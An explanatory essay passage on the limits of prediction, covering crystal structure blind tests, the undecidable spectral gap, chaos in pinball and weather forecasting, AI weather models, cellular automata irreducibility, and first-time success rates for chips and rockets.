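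The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre measures progress in crystal structure prediction with blind tests. It collects crystal structures that researchers have determined but not yet published, then asks entrants to predict each one from the compound's chemical diagram and some basic information about how it crystallised. *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest results. The seven targets included a small agricultural chemical, a copper compound, a salt and a very flexible drug candidate.

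In the first of the test's two stages, entrants had to generate a set of structures that included the real one. Many methods did this for the agricultural chemical, which is small though flexible, but only a few groups succeeded with the more complex targets. A little experimental data helped considerably. According to CCDC's *Overcoming Pharmaceutical and Other Materials Issues Before They Exist*, one exercise showed that predictions combined with a powder's X-ray pattern can reveal a structure when no single crystal is available.

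In the second stage, 22 groups ranked standard sets of candidate structures by stability. The second part of *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (2024) reports that DFT methods overall agreed with experiment to within their expected errors. For the drug candidate, they consistently placed the known crystals about 1 kcal/mol or more above the most stable predicted structure. This suggests that a more stable form exists that nobody has made yet, the kind of warning that would have been valuable to Abbott in 1996.

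The calculation would not have shown Abbott when the second form would appear, or whether it ever would. That depends on how the first tiny crystal happens to form, and the timing can't be predicted from the lowest energy alone. A drug company warned of a hidden form can try to make it in the laboratory before it turns up in the factory. Experiments are still needed here, but the calculation makes them much better targeted.

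### The undecidable spectral gap

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible material, whether it has a *spectral gap*, which is a difference in energy between its lowest state and its next lowest. The gap matters because materials with one behave very differently at low temperatures from materials without one. Critics of prediction sometimes cite this proof, which seems to settle the argument.

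The proof relies on Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Cubitt and colleagues designed a flat grid of quantum particles whose lowest-energy state contains a record of a computer running a program. One of the numbers describing the forces between neighbouring particles encodes the program, and reaching the end of the program adds a little energy.

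The energy added by a single computer would shrink towards zero as the grid grew. Cubitt and colleagues therefore used a pattern of tiles that contains squares of many sizes, and placed a copy of the computer along one edge of each square. If the program stops, every large enough square adds a little energy, and the total grows without limit as the grid grows. They combined the grid with a second system that has no gap of its own. If the program stops, the extra energy pushes that system's states far above the lowest state, which leaves a gap. Otherwise, the states remain close to the lowest one and there is no gap. No method can therefore always determine whether there is a gap, because such a method would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

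The proof is about an infinite grid, but every real sample is finite. For a finite grid, a computer could in principle calculate the gap, though it might take an extremely long time. The proof does rule out a general rule for safely extrapolating from small simulations. In some of these models, every grid up to a certain size looks gapless, and then a gap suddenly appears in larger grids. No algorithm can calculate that size for all of these models.

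Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial". Each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and the forces must have exactly the right values. They point out that physicists may still be able to solve particular cases, as they have for several simpler models. Like the hardness proofs for molecules, their proof is about the worst case.

Small changes to the model may also undo the result. Researchers extended it in 2020 to particles in a line, but *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) showed that adding a certain force to that model, however weak, makes the question decidable again. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia do not know whether the same is true of the original grid, and suspect that no equally simple change would disrupt the result there. In any case, a designer could find out whether a particular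 sample has a gap by cooling it and measuring it.

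## Chaos, from pinball to the weather

The materials in the undecidability proof are artificial, but chaos occurs in simple machines whose laws physicists have known for centuries. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses one such machine to argue that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger simplifies the game to a ball bouncing between three round disks at the top of the table. The player wants to keep it there for as long as possible. Heninger treats the table as flat and frictionless, and the ball as a point that loses no speed when it bounces. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two disks is at least 5 cm.

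Suppose the ball heads for a disk along a line that passes a distance *b* from its centre. It hits the disk at an angle *θ* from the head-on point, where *b* = *R* sin *θ*. A second ball, on a parallel path a tiny distance d*b* to one side, hits at an angle that differs by d*θ* = d*b*/(*R* cos *θ*).

The balls bounce off the disk as light bounces off a mirror. Turning a mirror by some angle turns the reflected light by twice that angle, so the two balls leave in directions that differ by 2d*θ*. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

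2*L* d*θ* = 2*L* d*b*/(*R* cos *θ*) ≥ (2*L*/*R*) d*b*,

because cos *θ* is never more than 1. With these measurements 2*L*/*R* is 5, so every bounce makes the error at least five times larger.

After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom (about 10⁻¹⁰ m) has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit the next disk in the middle, the other would miss it.

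In general, if each bounce multiplies the error by exactly five, a starting error *δ* grows to a size *Δ* after

*N* = ln(*Δ*/*δ*) / ln 5

bounces. The starting precision appears only inside a logarithm, so improving it achieves little. A measurement a million times more precise buys ln(10⁶)/ln 5, or about 8.6, more bounces.

| Starting error | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 4 |
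| 0.001 mm | 7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 22 |

Greater intelligence would not help with the calculation, which a patient schoolchild could do with a ruler and compasses. Better instruments would help a little, but quantum mechanics limits how far they can improve. The more precisely a ball's position is defined, the less precisely its speed is, and uncertainty in either spoils the prediction.

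Heninger puts this limit at the diameter of an atom, which is too large. The uncertainty is smaller for heavier objects, and for an 80-gram ball moving at about a metre a second, the best compromise between knowing its position and knowing its speed leaves the position uncertain by around 10⁻¹⁷ m. Gravitational-wave detectors already measure smaller movements of their mirrors. But correcting the limit by a factor of ten million extends the prediction by only ten bounces, and in practice heat and vibration would ruin it much earlier.

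A superintelligence could not avoid this problem by doing the quantum calculation. In quantum mechanics the ball is a small packet of waves, whose centre follows the ordinary path while its width grows at each bounce, as the error did. Once the packet has spread over the whole table, the theory gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

### Control without prediction

Heninger admits some people are very good at pinball. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and stay away from the disks. Heninger takes this as support for the argument, because experts score by avoiding the part of the table they cannot predict.

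The best pinball players can keep a game going until they are too tired to continue. Critics think this refutes Heninger's argument, which included the claim that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well. Their main point is that controlling a system is a different task from predicting it, and often an easier one.

Suppose a machine could track the ball and nudge it back on course after every bounce. If it can measure and correct the ball's path to within 0.1 mm, the error grows to about 0.5 mm by the next disk, and the machine then removes most of it. It doesn't have to predict where the ball will be twelve bounces later. A decent camera and a fast motor would be enough for thousands of bounces, whereas twelve bounces without corrections take atomic precision. Some experimental fusion reactors, which hold hot gas in place with magnets, work this way.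 The gas would hit the wall within a fraction of a second if the control system did not keep adjusting the magnets.

Control can even work without any measurement. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically if someone gives it a hard push. But it will stand upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. For a single pendulum of length *ℓ*, the pivot's top speed has to exceed

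√(2*gℓ*),

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. This is the speed that an object reaches by falling a distance *ℓ*. A 10 cm pendulum needs 1.4 metres a second, which a pivot moving 1 cm either side of its middle position reaches at about 22 vibrations a second. A double pendulum with arms of that length needs somewhat faster shaking. The engineer has not predicted the chaotic motion but has replaced it with a motion that is easy to predict.

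Another objection is that Heninger's argument proves too much. Chaos is common and planning requires prediction, so the same reasoning implies that humans can't build anything complicated. Humans do build complicated things because much of the world is regular enough to plan around. A sceptic would have to show that humans have already found nearly all of that regularity, and nobody has.

The critics are right that a limit on prediction is not a limit on skill, but control works in their examples only under certain conditions. The controller has to sense the error and have enough force to correct it before it grows too large. It also has to know how the system will respond to a push, which for a new device may itself require experiments. A guided missile can correct its course all the way to the target, but a controller cannot do this for anything it has released into the air or the sea.

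### The two-week limit

The weather is a harder test of both sides because it is too large to control. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which suggested that forecasts would become useless after about two weeks.

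In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than pinball, where each halving of the starting error extends the prediction by the same amount. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within minutes and soon spread to larger ones. Measuring finer and finer details therefore adds less and less time to a weather forecast, rather than another five days for every halving of the error.

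A simple sum illustrates this. Suppose that errors take five days to spread through the largest weather systems, and that at each smaller scale, half the size of the one before, they take only 63 per cent as long (the ratio for simple turbulence). Even if the first error is infinitely small, the total time is

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The five days are only for illustration, and the real atmosphere is more complicated. But the sum shows how a fixed limit can exist that no improvement in measurement will extend. Many meteorologists reserve the name *butterfly effect* for this kind of limit rather than for ordinary chaos.

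More realistic simulations give similar figures. In one, cutting today's starting errors to a tenth extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Comparisons of nearly identical simulated atmospheres put the limit at about 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how tiny differences spread in such simulations. These differences scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, then travel outwards as waves, and after about two weeks affect even the largest weather patterns.

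Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from almost the same start, so these limits all come from models. A wind tunnel allows something closer to an experiment. In *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) used 1,000 seconds of measurements of turbulent air, taken 25,000 times a second. They searched the record for moments when the flow had nearly repeated itself and tracked how the matching stretches drifted apart. At first the difference grew exponentially, in proportion to its starting size. It then entered a slower stage of the kind Lorenz's argument requires, and eventually its size no longer depended on how small it had been at the start.

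The measurements covered one component of the wind at one point, so two moments that matched there may have differed elsewhere in the tunnel. The result still supports the theory behind the two-week limit, though it can't confirm the figure of two weeks.

### Forecasts made with the answer in hand

Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning forecasting model from Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, a program repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make GraphCast's forecast match the best available reconstruction of the weather that followed.

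The adjustments were no larger than the usual uncertainty in such data, yet they cut the squared error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by 77 per cent in the worst of the 732 cases. The program also adjusted a set of 61 cases over 32 days, with higher numerical precision. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the customary standard and were detectably better than unadjusted ones for 33 days. Vonich and Hakim argue that no starting point could produce such forecasts if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks.

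Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather in advance. It also did not yield a general rule for correcting the starting data. When Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every case, the error fell by only 1 or 2 per cent. Almost all of the benefit came from details specific to each day, which a forecaster would have to measure.

A more serious doubt is whether the adjustments made the starting data more accurate or merely compensated for flaws in GraphCast. A pinball player who knows where the ball ended up could find a starting point that leads there on a plan of the table, even if the plan is slightly wrong. Vonich and Hakim checked by giving the adjusted data to a second model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by at most 21 per cent, at four days, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

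*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) adds to this doubt. Adjusting the starting data reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 79 per cent. Vonich and Hakim also tried leaving the starting data alone and adjusting the model's internal numbers for each forecast, which reduced the error by 76 per cent. They therefore could not tell from a good match with the real weather whether the starting data or the model had been wrong.

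They then accepted a change to the starting data only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, and put the other corrections into GraphCast. The table gives the average reduction in error over ten days from the new starting data alone.

| Changes accepted | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| All that helped GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Only those that helped both models | 31% | 21% |

More than half of GraphCast's apparent gain disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from compensating for the model's own errors. The remainder is also uncertain, because the two models learned from the same data and may share some mistakes. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that possible overfitting makes their 30-day interpretation less certain. The limit may still be longer than two weeks, but these experiments are weak evidence of that.

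### Accurate models that lack the butterfly effect

Models like GraphCast are also poorly suited to finding the limit of predictability. Selz and Craig cut the starting uncertainty to a thousandth of its usual size and compared six AI models with a detailed physics-based simulation. Some of the AI models showed no fast early growth of errors, as if the atmosphere had no fixed limit. Others did, but only because of numerical noise, which in some cases vanished when the same model ran on a different type of processor.

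*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. This result is not fully independent of Selz and Craig's, because it uses the same starting date. Three of the four models also began with small-scale errors already near their maximum size, so only the fourth had much room to show the missing growth.

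*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that also accounts for why these models forecast so well. The proposed cause is *coarse-graining*, which means describing a system by a few large-scale quantities and ignoring the fine detail. The training data leave out most small, fast motions, so a model learns their average effect on the large weather systems but not the rapid growth of error they cause.

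To test this, the team used a simple set of equations in which 8 slow quantities interact with 256 fast ones. A neural network given only the slow quantities, at widely spaced moments, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. An identical network given everything behaved much more like the real equations, but its forecasts of the slow quantities were about seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. It comes in four versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As the step shrinks from 24 hours to one, errors grow in a more realistic way, and the useful forecast falls from 9.3 days to 2.0. (Part of this fall may have a duller cause, because a model that takes 24 times as many steps has 24 times as many chances to add an error of its own.)

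Weather forecasting gives some reason to expect that a superintelligence would find shortcuts. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one earlier estimate was that forecasting from past weather alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. Modern models do it with around 40. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today, which modern models don't need to do. But they still needed the 40 years of measurements, and they did not remove the limit on detailed forecasts.

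Beyond two weeks, forecasting only some features of the weather has worked better than forecasting all of them. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI models for a simulated year and found that such models often break down over long periods, for example by drifting or no longer reproducing the seasons. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, instead trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather. Its forecasts for five to six weeks ahead beat those of the leading European physics-based system on several measures. Such a forecast might show that a month will probably be wetter than usual, but not whether it will rain on a given day.

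Chaos would also make it hard for a superintelligence to control the weather. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped in the early days of computing that people would do so, and some of Heninger's critics make a similar suggestion. If a butterfly can cause a hurricane, another butterfly in the right place should be able to prevent one. But finding that place would require forecasting the effect of a tiny push two weeks ahead, which nobody can do. Larger pushes closer to the event would be easier to aim, but they would need far more energy and a dense network of instruments to show whether they were working. Such an effort would be hard to keep secret.

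### Machines that depend on turbulence

Most machines, unlike the weather, have parts that move along fixed paths, and engineers add friction or feedback so that small disturbances die away. An error that shrinks by half at every step is harmless however long the machine runs. The two-week limit also matters little for a device that does its work within minutes. Chaos is therefore not a general obstacle to building something new that works the first time.

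Some devices can't avoid chaos. Engines rely on turbulence to mix fuel with air, and the flow around a fast aircraft is turbulent. But designers usually need to know only averages, such as the drag on a wing or the rate at which fuel burns, and these can be predictable even when the path of each swirl is not. Similarly, nobody can predict where a pinball will be after 30 bounces, but simulating a million slightly different launches gives a good estimate of how many balls will leave on the left.

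Getting such averages from first principles takes an enormous amount of computing. The difficulty depends on the *Reynolds number*, which is the speed of the flow times its size, divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity (its resistance to flow relative to its density). As this number rises, the smallest swirls get smaller compared with the largest, in proportion to its three-quarter power. A full simulation has to resolve them in three dimensions and take correspondingly short steps in time, so the total work grows roughly as

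(*Re*^(3/4))⁴ = *Re*³,

where *Re* is the Reynolds number. A flow with ten times the Reynolds number takes about a thousand times as much computing. For a whole aircraft the number runs to tens of millions, so engineers simulate the large swirls or just the average flow. They represent the rest with approximate formulas, whose constants they calibrate against wind-tunnel measurements.

Faster computers and better approximations reduce this obstacle, unlike the one in pinball. A superintelligence with a lot of computing power could probably do without many of today's wind-tunnel tests. It would have the most trouble where a small error in the average leads to a very different prediction for the whole device, as with unstable combustion in a rocket engine or a fusion capsule close to ignition.

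Averages can also hide the event that breaks the machine. A turbine blade may survive the typical load for years and then snap in one rare gust. Estimating how often such gusts occur takes a very long simulation or a very long record, and a new machine has no record of its extremes until somebody runs it. Learned models are a doubtful substitute, since Hassanzadeh and colleagues list the failure to forecast unprecedented extremes among the known weaknesses of AI weather models.

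## Computational irreducibility and its shortcuts

Wolfram thinks many processes would be hard to predict even for someone who knew their rules and starting conditions perfectly, because working out the result takes too much computing. Nobody can forecast a pinball's path for long either, but that is because nobody can measure its starting position exactly. Wolfram's favourite examples are *cellular automata*, which are rows or grids of cells that all change step by step according to the same fixed rule. Von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced them in the 1940s to study machines that copy themselves.

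### Rule 30

In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row and each is white (0) or black (1). A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is Rule 30:

| Left, middle, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
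| Next colour of the middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 30.) A single black cell produces these first five rows:

```
0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell of the third row is white, for example, because the three cells above it are all black and the rule turns 111 into 0. As the pattern grows, regular stripes appear along its left side, but much of the rest looks random.

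The direct way to find the colour of the middle cell a million steps later is to work out every earlier cell that could affect it, about half a trillion of them. Some rules allow a much quicker method. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. A single black cell produces a pattern of nested triangles, and comparing two binary numbers of at most 20 digits gives the colour of any cell a million steps later.

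Wolfram believes that Rule 30 has no such trick, which would make it computationally irreducible, but he has not proved this. In 2019 he offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether finding the middle cell after *n* steps takes at least about *n* operations. Even a proof that it does would not rule out a method much faster than direct simulation, which takes about *n*²/2 operations.

Computational irreducibility is different from chaos. A computer runs Rule 30 without rounding or measurement error, so with enough time it can compute any later row correctly. Chaos can also occur without irreducibility. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. An error in the starting number doubles at every step, but anyone who knew that number exactly could jump straight to the thousandth step by multiplying it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and dropping the whole part.

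### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram extends the argument from cellular automata to nature with his *Principle of Computational Equivalence*, which holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. This would include a turbulent river, a human brain and an AI system. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that a forecaster who could always predict such a system without computing each step would have to be more sophisticated than the system, and the principle implies that no forecaster is.

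The principle is a conjecture, and its key phrases, "almost all" and "obviously simple", have no exact definitions. Its best support comes from Rule 110. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that this rule is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that predicting it is as hard as any problem an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. If most experts are right about such problems, even an enormous number of processors running in parallel could not dramatically speed up the prediction in every case.

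But a universal computer can run easy programs as well as hard ones. If someone sets up Rule 110 to add two numbers, a forecaster can skip the steps and add the numbers directly. Universality is evidence that some starting rows have no shortcut, but it doesn't show that a typical row has none, let alone one that an engineer chose.

### Wolfram's neural networks

Wolfram also tested whether neural networks could find shortcuts. He trained one with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide. The network was given the first half of each pattern and had to predict the second. Its predictions were usually right where the pattern was simple, but where the pattern was complicated they matched only its rough appearance, and small mistakes made everything after them wrong. More training helped, though Wolfram doubted that training even longer would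 help much more.

Wolfram got similar results with the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects move under their mutual gravity. The network predicted simple paths fairly well and complicated ones badly. He counts this as further evidence that the problem is irreducible, but it is weak evidence, because one network's failure to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists. The networks were also tiny by the standards of 2024.

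Protein folding is a harder case for Wolfram, because AlphaFold found a shortcut through a process that nobody could simulate in full. He suggests that it succeeded partly because people judge the result by features that matter to humans, such as the general shape, but this understates its accuracy. In the 2020 contest that made AlphaFold 2 famous, the judges compared its predictions with measured positions, and the typical error along a protein's backbone was about the width of an atom. Wolfram accepts that AlphaFold has probably found regularities that scientists did not know about.

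Wolfram calls such regularities *pockets of computational reducibility*, and he thinks every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them. Science works by finding them, and much technology depends on them. He also says that many of the equations engineers study tend to avoid irreducibility, with turbulence as a notable exception. These concessions make his argument much weaker as a case against a superintelligent inventor. He concludes only that AI will never solve *all* of science, because there will always be surprises outside the pockets.

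In a trial closer to invention, he looked for an automaton that would grow from a single cell and die out after exactly 50 steps. His program started with a random rule, changed one entry at a time, ran each new version, and kept whichever lasted closest to 50 steps. With three colours and 27 entries in the rule, only one of the searches he shows succeeded within 100 generations. With four colours and 64 entries, more of the searches succeeded, because a search with more possible changes is less likely to get stuck.

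The program could not predict what a rule would do, yet it found rules that did what Wolfram wanted. A superintelligence could also invent this way if it could simulate each candidate accurately. No one would be able to explain why the resulting design worked, so its margin for error would be hard to judge.

### Ignoring the details

A forecaster rarely needs every detail. An engineer, for example, can calculate the pressure in a tyre without following individual air molecules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) asked whether the same kind of coarse-graining works on cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, reduced each block to a simpler description, and looked for a new rule that predicted the simplified blocks. Running the old rule and then simplifying had to give exactly the same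 answer as simplifying first and then running the new rule.

Their clearest example is Rule 146. A cell is black at the next step if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black, and is white otherwise. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three of its cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. One step of Rule 128 covers three steps of Rule 146.

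This works because Rule 146 can produce three black cells in a row only from five black cells in a row, as checking the possibilities shows. Those five can have come only from seven, and the seven from nine. A block of three cells is therefore black after three steps only if it and the blocks on either side were all black at the start, which is what Rule 128 requires.

Rule 128 is simple enough to predict without running it. A solid stretch of 1,000 black blocks loses one block from each end at every step, so it disappears after 500 steps, which correspond to 1,500 steps of Rule 146. One line of arithmetic therefore gives a correct forecast about Rule 146, which is a complicated system.

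But the forecast leaves out almost everything else. Each block can have eight patterns, and the new description treats seven of them as identical. If the starting row is random, about one block in eight is black, and after three steps only about one in 512 is. The simplified picture soon turns white almost everywhere, while Rule 146 keeps producing intricate patterns that are too narrow to appear in it.

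Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some at every level of complexity. They failed with the other 16, including Rule 30, and didn't know whether they had lacked computing power or there was a deeper reason. For Rule 110, the only one of the 256 proved irreducible, they found a shortcut that was correct but nearly useless. It records only the pattern 01010, which can occur in the starting row but is never produced by Rule 110, so the record is blank after the first step. Their other simplifications of Rule 110 removed less than a quarter of the possible block patterns, and they did not show that the resulting rules were easier to predict.

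They had therefore disproved the claim that an irreducible system is unpredictable in *every* respect. Whether anyone can predict what matters to an engineer depends on the system, and the tyre is better evidence of that than Rule 110.

*From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, treats such successes as lucky exceptions. One of its arguments is that most possible data sequences have no short description. There are 2ⁿ sequences of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs that are more than 20 bits shorter, so fewer than one sequence in a million can be shortened that much. It also points out that no algorithm can find the shortest description in every case where a short one exists.

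Both points are correct, but neither gives an inventor much reason to worry. Physical laws and repeated parts give engineers' measurements a great deal of structure, so the measurements are not a random sample of all possible sequences. An engineer can also work with a good description without knowing whether it is the shortest.

### Designing around irreducibility

Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed irreducibility in *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), a Machine Learning Street Talk debate that ran more than four hours. They spent about 13 minutes near the start on what it implies for the limits of intelligence, and returned to it later when discussing probabilistic prediction. One listener, commenting on the forum post *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, complained that Wolfram kept coming back to irreducibility even though Yudkowsky's argument might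 not depend on it.

That complaint is reasonable about AI risk in general, since an AI system could do great harm with technology that already exists. Irreducibility matters more to the narrower claim that a superintelligence could invent a new device without testing it. Even there, it only means that something has to carry out every step, and a computer can often do that. An experiment becomes necessary when nature runs the process much faster than any computer could and there is no way to skip most of the steps. In chemistry, a reaction can often finish long before a step-by-step simulation of it would.

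A designer can often avoid the problem by choosing a system that is easy to predict. John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, is universal, and a random starting pattern usually has to be run to find out what it will do. But in 2000 Paul Rendell built a working computer inside it. He used small patterns with known behaviour, such as the *glider*, which moves diagonally across the grid, and left enough empty space between them that they met only in ways he had planned. Such orderly patterns are also much faster to simulate. A method Bill Gosper published in 1984 stores what each repeated block does, and can advance some orderly patterns trillions of steps in seconds.

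But someone had to discover the parts first. Richard Guy noticed the glider while following another pattern in Conway's Game of Life step by step. Nobody had deduced it from the game's rules, even though they are simple. Following a pattern in the Game of Life takes only time and patience, but discovering a new physical part may take a laboratory.

Protein design is a case from the real world. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed Top7, a protein with a shape that nobody had seen in nature. They made it, and its measured structure matched the design to within about the width of an atom. This was 17 years before AlphaFold 2 could reliably predict the shapes of natural proteins. Designing a protein turned out to be easier than predicting one, because the designers were free to pick a sequence that strongly favoured a single shape, whereas evolution had no reason to make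 its proteins easy to predict. (Their program did rely on data from measured proteins.)

Top7 had no function, however. Designing new enzymes, which have to speed up a chemical reaction, was much harder. The early ones worked poorly until researchers improved them by making and testing many variants. A useful device has to do a particular job, and the designs that do it well may not be among those that are easy to predict.

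The designer has least choice when the device must act on something that already exists. Nobody designed the human immune system, ecosystems or the weather to be predictable, and a device that interacts with one of them takes on its complexity. Anything that reproduces and evolves after release is also hard to predict, because each generation changes the conditions for the next. A designer might still predict a broad outcome, such as whether the thing will spread at all, and an attacker might not care about the details. But the designer would need to know which broad outcomes are predictable, and for a system that nobody has observed, simulation can show this only if the model already includes every effect that matters.

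## Chips, rockets and other machines meant to work first time

Rendell could build a computer inside the Game of Life because he used parts whose behaviour he already knew. Designers of real computer chips do much the same when they join billions of transistors into standard circuits that treat every signal as a 0 or a 1. A program can then simulate the logic of the design exactly without calculating what any electron does, so a digital chip should have a better chance than any other complex machine of working the first time.

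### The first batch of chips

The chip industry's usual measure is *first-silicon success*, the share of projects whose first manufactured version is ready for production. The others need a *respin*, in which engineers correct the design and have it manufactured again. That takes months and can cost tens of millions of dollars.

Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and checking chips, surveys the industry with Wilson Research Group. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* gives the results up to 2020. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* adds the 2022 result, and Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* gives the two latest figures.

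| Survey | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2016 | 30 to 33% |
| 2018 | 26% |
| 2020 | 32% |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14% |
| 2026 | 5% |

Siemens changed how it recruits respondents after 2022, so part of the drop to 14 per cent may come from asking different people. That change doesn't explain the drop to 5 per cent. Siemens also sells checking software, so it has no reason to play the problem down. It notes that chips now contain more processors, run more built-in software and have to meet more safety and security requirements, but does not claim to have shown that this caused the decline. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says the fall is especially sharp among firms that used to buy chips and now design their own.

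These failures happen despite extensive simulation. According to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which had 604 participants, checking the design takes roughly half of a project's time. Mistakes in the logic are still a major cause of respins. The circuit does what the engineers specified, but they specified the wrong thing or overlooked a case. Other respins come from problems with built-in software, security, power and timing.

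A logic error is visible in the design file, so a superintelligence could find it without measuring anything and might do far better than 5 per cent. It could not try every case, because a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, which would take about 10²² years to check at a billion a second. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a circuit is correct, and they have done so more often since 1994, when Intel's Pentium processor turned out to get some divisions wrong because five entries were missing from a table. But a proof only shows that the circuit matches its specification, and somebody has to think of everything that belongs in it.

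A chip's timing and power use depend on physics as well as logic. To predict them, designers use transistor models, which the factory has calibrated by making and measuring test chips. Someone who invented a new kind of transistor would have no such models until they had made and measured some of those transistors.

Designers could also achieve more than the survey suggests if they had to. A real chip can run perhaps a million times faster than a detailed simulation of it, so a project that is behind schedule may do better to manufacture a chip that still has a few faults and find them by running it. Many of these first chips start up and run most of their software, which might be enough for an attacker.

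### Maiden flights

Rocket builders' models are much less exact than chip designers', and rocket parts work close to their limits. Seradata's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025) gives the early flight record of 40 rockets that first flew between 2010 and March 2025.

| Flight | Rockets | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Second | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| Third | 18 | 1 | 6% |
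| Fourth | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Fifth | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The improvement is partly an illusion, because some rockets that failed on their first flight never flew again. A successful first flight does not prove that the design is sound. Long March 5 and Vega-C both failed on their second flights after succeeding on their first.

Better computers have not obviously made first launches more reliable. In 2006 The Space Review counted the first orbital launch attempts of 48 rocket families, going back to the one that launched Sputnik, and found 21 failures and two partial successes. The failure rate was 44 per cent, almost the same as Seradata's. But many of the recent rockets came from new companies, whose inexperience may have cancelled out the benefit of better simulation.

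Experience makes a large difference. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, looked at American developers that had already made at least five successful launches. Of these developers' 151 first and second flights between 1980 and 2017, 15 failed. Many of the rockets were existing models with a new engine or upper stage, so the low failure rate reflects familiar designs as well as skilled designers.

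Cross and Vesely, who wrote the paper for NASA, also compare the record with the usual risk calculation, which estimates a rocket's chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts. These calculations have been far too optimistic about early flights because they describe a mature rocket, whose design errors, bad workmanship and faulty installation have mostly been found. A new rocket still has these faults, so its first flight can be ten times as likely to fail as a later one.

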